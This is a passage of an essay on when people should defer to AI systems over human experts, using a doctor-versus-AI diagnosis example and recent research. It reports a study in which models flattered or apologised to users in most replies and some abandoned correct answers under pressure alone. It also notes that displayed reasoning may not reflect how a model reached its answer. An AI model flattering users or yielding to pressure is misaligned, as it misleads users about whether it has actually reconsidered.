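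The table shows how the total-evidence answer changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Odds that the AI is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| The doctor also knows a fact that favours her diagnosis by 3 to 1 | 9 to 12 | 43% |
| The AI's errors and the doctor's have a correlation of 1/3 | 14 to 4 | 78% |

In the second row, the patient might have told the doctor that the same pain last year came from a stomach ulcer, which isn't in the file the AI read. If that history is three times as likely when the stomach is the cause, the doctor is now more likely to be right than the AI. Any such fact would be enough if it were more than 2.25 times as likely when the doctor is right. But if the doctor's 80% record already reflects what she usually learns by talking to patients, counting the ulcer separately would count it twice.

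The third row favours the AI more because the doctor now makes some of the same mistakes as the AI, and shared mistakes don't cause disagreements, as in the faulty textbook example.

All three rows depend on the 90% and 80% still applying when the two disagree, but disagreements tend to involve harder cases. The hospital would learn more by counting how often the AI was right in past disagreements.

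Lange's own proposal is to defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI probably did not consider

The conditions are sensible for a doctor who uses an AI every day. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly argues that people should never trust an AI blindly, however well designed it is. But an AI that rules on a dispute between experts always contradicts at least one of them, so the third condition will apply whenever that expert is about as reliable as the AI. Lange sets no threshold for "comparably", and a patient who doesn't defer still has to decide what to do. The patient can use the odds to decide, provided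 someone can estimate how reliable each side is.

Lange suggests that a doctor who knows about the ulcer tell the AI and ask again. If the AI changes its diagnosis, the disagreement is over. If it doesn't, they still disagree, but both have now considered the ulcer.

Pozzi and Jongsma doubt that finding the better authority should settle such disagreements, because medical decisions also involve values and risks. The example supports them. If the opinions were reversed, with the doctor suspecting the heart and the AI suspecting the stomach, the probability of a heart problem would be only 31%, but sending the patient home would still be reckless. The hospital should admit the patient whichever of them suspects the heart.

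### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

Physicists have relied on some simulations that were in practice inscrutable, although some people think nobody should defer to reasoning they can't inspect. These were Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to estimate a result. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that such simulations interested the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who coined the term "epistemic opacity" for processes whose steps people can't follow.

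In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) replies that laypeople already defer to reasoning they can't follow. People leave home when forecasters warn of a hurricane, although few of them understand the forecast. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning fully. If this kind of deference is reasonable, relying on an AI isn't wrong just because the user can't follow its reasoning.

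This is a good argument against a complete ban on opaque AI, but a doctor's reasoning is opaque mainly to people without medical training. Another doctor can examine it and find mistakes. Ross acknowledges that with very complex models, even the engineers may not know how each piece of data affected the result.

Ross also uses the successful relationship between experts and laypeople as a model. People are right to believe a hurricane warning when forecasters broadly agree and have a good public record. But a patient whose two specialists contradict each other can't simply defer to the experts, so the model gives no guidance on what to do when an AI offers an opinion too.

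Human experts are also accountable. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can trust colleagues whose work they don't understand only because those colleagues can be held responsible, and an AI can't be. *Of Opaque Oracles* answers that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it in this sense, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. This argument is convincing for proteins, because biologists can compare a prediction with a measurement, but less so for the origin of COVID-19, where nobody has anything to compare the answer with.

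According to *The epistemic cost of opacity*, a doctor who relies on an opaque but reliable AI is lucky when its answer is true, and so doesn't really know it. Most patients would care more about whether the diagnosis is correct than about whether their doctor knows it in this sense. But opacity can also hide where a system goes wrong. Suppose one AI makes mistakes on a random 10% of patients. Another is always wrong about the 10% who have pacemakers and always right about everyone else. A doctor who knew this would ignore the second AI for patients with pacemakers and could rely on it completely for the rest. Otherwise, she has to treat both systems as 90% reliable.

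Good testing can partly replace inspection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that doctors often use drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. A trial could also find the pacemaker problem if its organisers reported results for patients with pacemakers separately. But someone would have to think of pacemakers first, and no trial is possible for a question that never gets an answer.

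### What happens when a user disagrees with the AI

A doctor who tells an AI about an ulcer needs it to respond to the new fact, not just to her displeasure. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models react to disagreement. They asked the models questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then sent scripted objections such as "That's completely false". One of the 14, Llama 3.3 70B, also classified all 32,340 replies.

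The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in about 1.5%. But they validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, in 85% of replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. The models apologized in response to 42% of strongly worded objections and 23% of mild ones.

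The models were usually right to keep their claims on the factual questions, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. The apologies are more worrying, since a user who reads one may think the AI has reconsidered when it has only repeated its claim.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Because some models often back down under pressure alone, a user can't tell from a changed answer whether the objection was sound.

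The scripted objections contained no new evidence, so the study doesn't show whether models respond more to good reasons than to pressure. The doctor could check this herself by opening two new conversations and objecting equally firmly in both, mentioning the ulcer in one and something irrelevant, such as the patient's job, in the other. If the AI changes its diagnosis both times, the ulcer probably wasn't the reason.

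Models also passed responsibility to a professional or other outside source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. This is usually sensible, but it does little to help someone whose two doctors already disagree.

### How visible reasoning affects trust

Many AI systems show users some of their chain of thought, the steps they write before an answer. Lack and colleagues argue that these steps make a system seem to think like a person, and that people who also believe it is cleverer than they are will tend to defer to it. The steps may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

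Lack and colleagues describe several experiments by other researchers but ran none of their own. In one medical study, an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants were practising pre-emption even though they had good evidence against the AI. In experiments on diagnosing skin diseases, laypeople who saw explanations tended to follow the AI too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

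The researchers recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers. That goes too far for disputes between experts. Rival experts need the AI's reasons to find mistakes in them, and the skin-disease experiments suggest that experienced physicians are harder to mislead than laypeople. A layperson may be better off with the AI's verdict, its record on similar questions and each expert's reply.

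### What happens if people stop becoming experts

Deferring to an AI all the time could leave fewer people able to correct it, even if each decision to defer is reasonable. Buccella (2026) argues that replacing human scientists would turn science into "a caricature of itself", because science's authority depends on shared human goals and experiences.

A more practical argument is that AI systems learn from evidence that people produced. AlphaFold, for example, learned from more than 150,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment, according to Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*. If people stopped doing such work because an AI's answers seemed good enough, later systems would have less new evidence to learn from.

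Experts who rely on AI may also lose their skills, a loss Lange calls expertise atrophy, and they might not notice. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do.

Suppose the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% because she has stopped practising. When she disagrees with the 90% AI, the odds in its favour rise from 9:4 to 6:1. Deferring to it looks more sensible, so she practises even less. But she would now get right 60 of every 100 cases that the AI gets wrong, down from 80. A younger doctor who learned medicine mainly from the AI might repeat its mistakes, and her agreement with it would add as little evidence as the followers' agreement with their guru in Goldman's example.

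Schliesser expects AI to make real expertise more valuable, because someone very skilled has to check its answers at the frontier of research. This is probably true, but it doesn't guarantee there will be enough experts. Schliesser also expects checking to become harder and more expensive as people understand a subject less well, and quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI tools to a helicopter that takes you straight to your destination, so you miss the benefits of the journey.

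Trainees learn a lot from routine work, which AI may take over first. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did far fewer readings when they used AI, which saves experienced doctors time but could leave trainees with less practice. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) say AI now lets novices produce expert-level work, so a supervisor may find it harder to tell who has learned the skill.

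The danger is smaller when something other than an expert can catch the AI's mistakes. A proof checker will reject a bad proof even if no mathematician understands it, and an election will expose a bad forecast. The danger is greater in medicine, because many errors are found only if a doctor suspects them and orders another test.

Lange thinks partial deference would protect human skills, because experts would have to stay alert for reasons to overrule the AI. That may not be enough if they begin with the AI's answer and nearly always accept it. A hospital could instead have doctors diagnose a random fifth of their patients before seeing the AI's recommendation. They could still use its advice afterwards, so the main drawback would be the extra time. The hospital would also get a record of cases where the doctors' independent diagnoses differed from the AI's, and could follow up those patients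 to see which were right.
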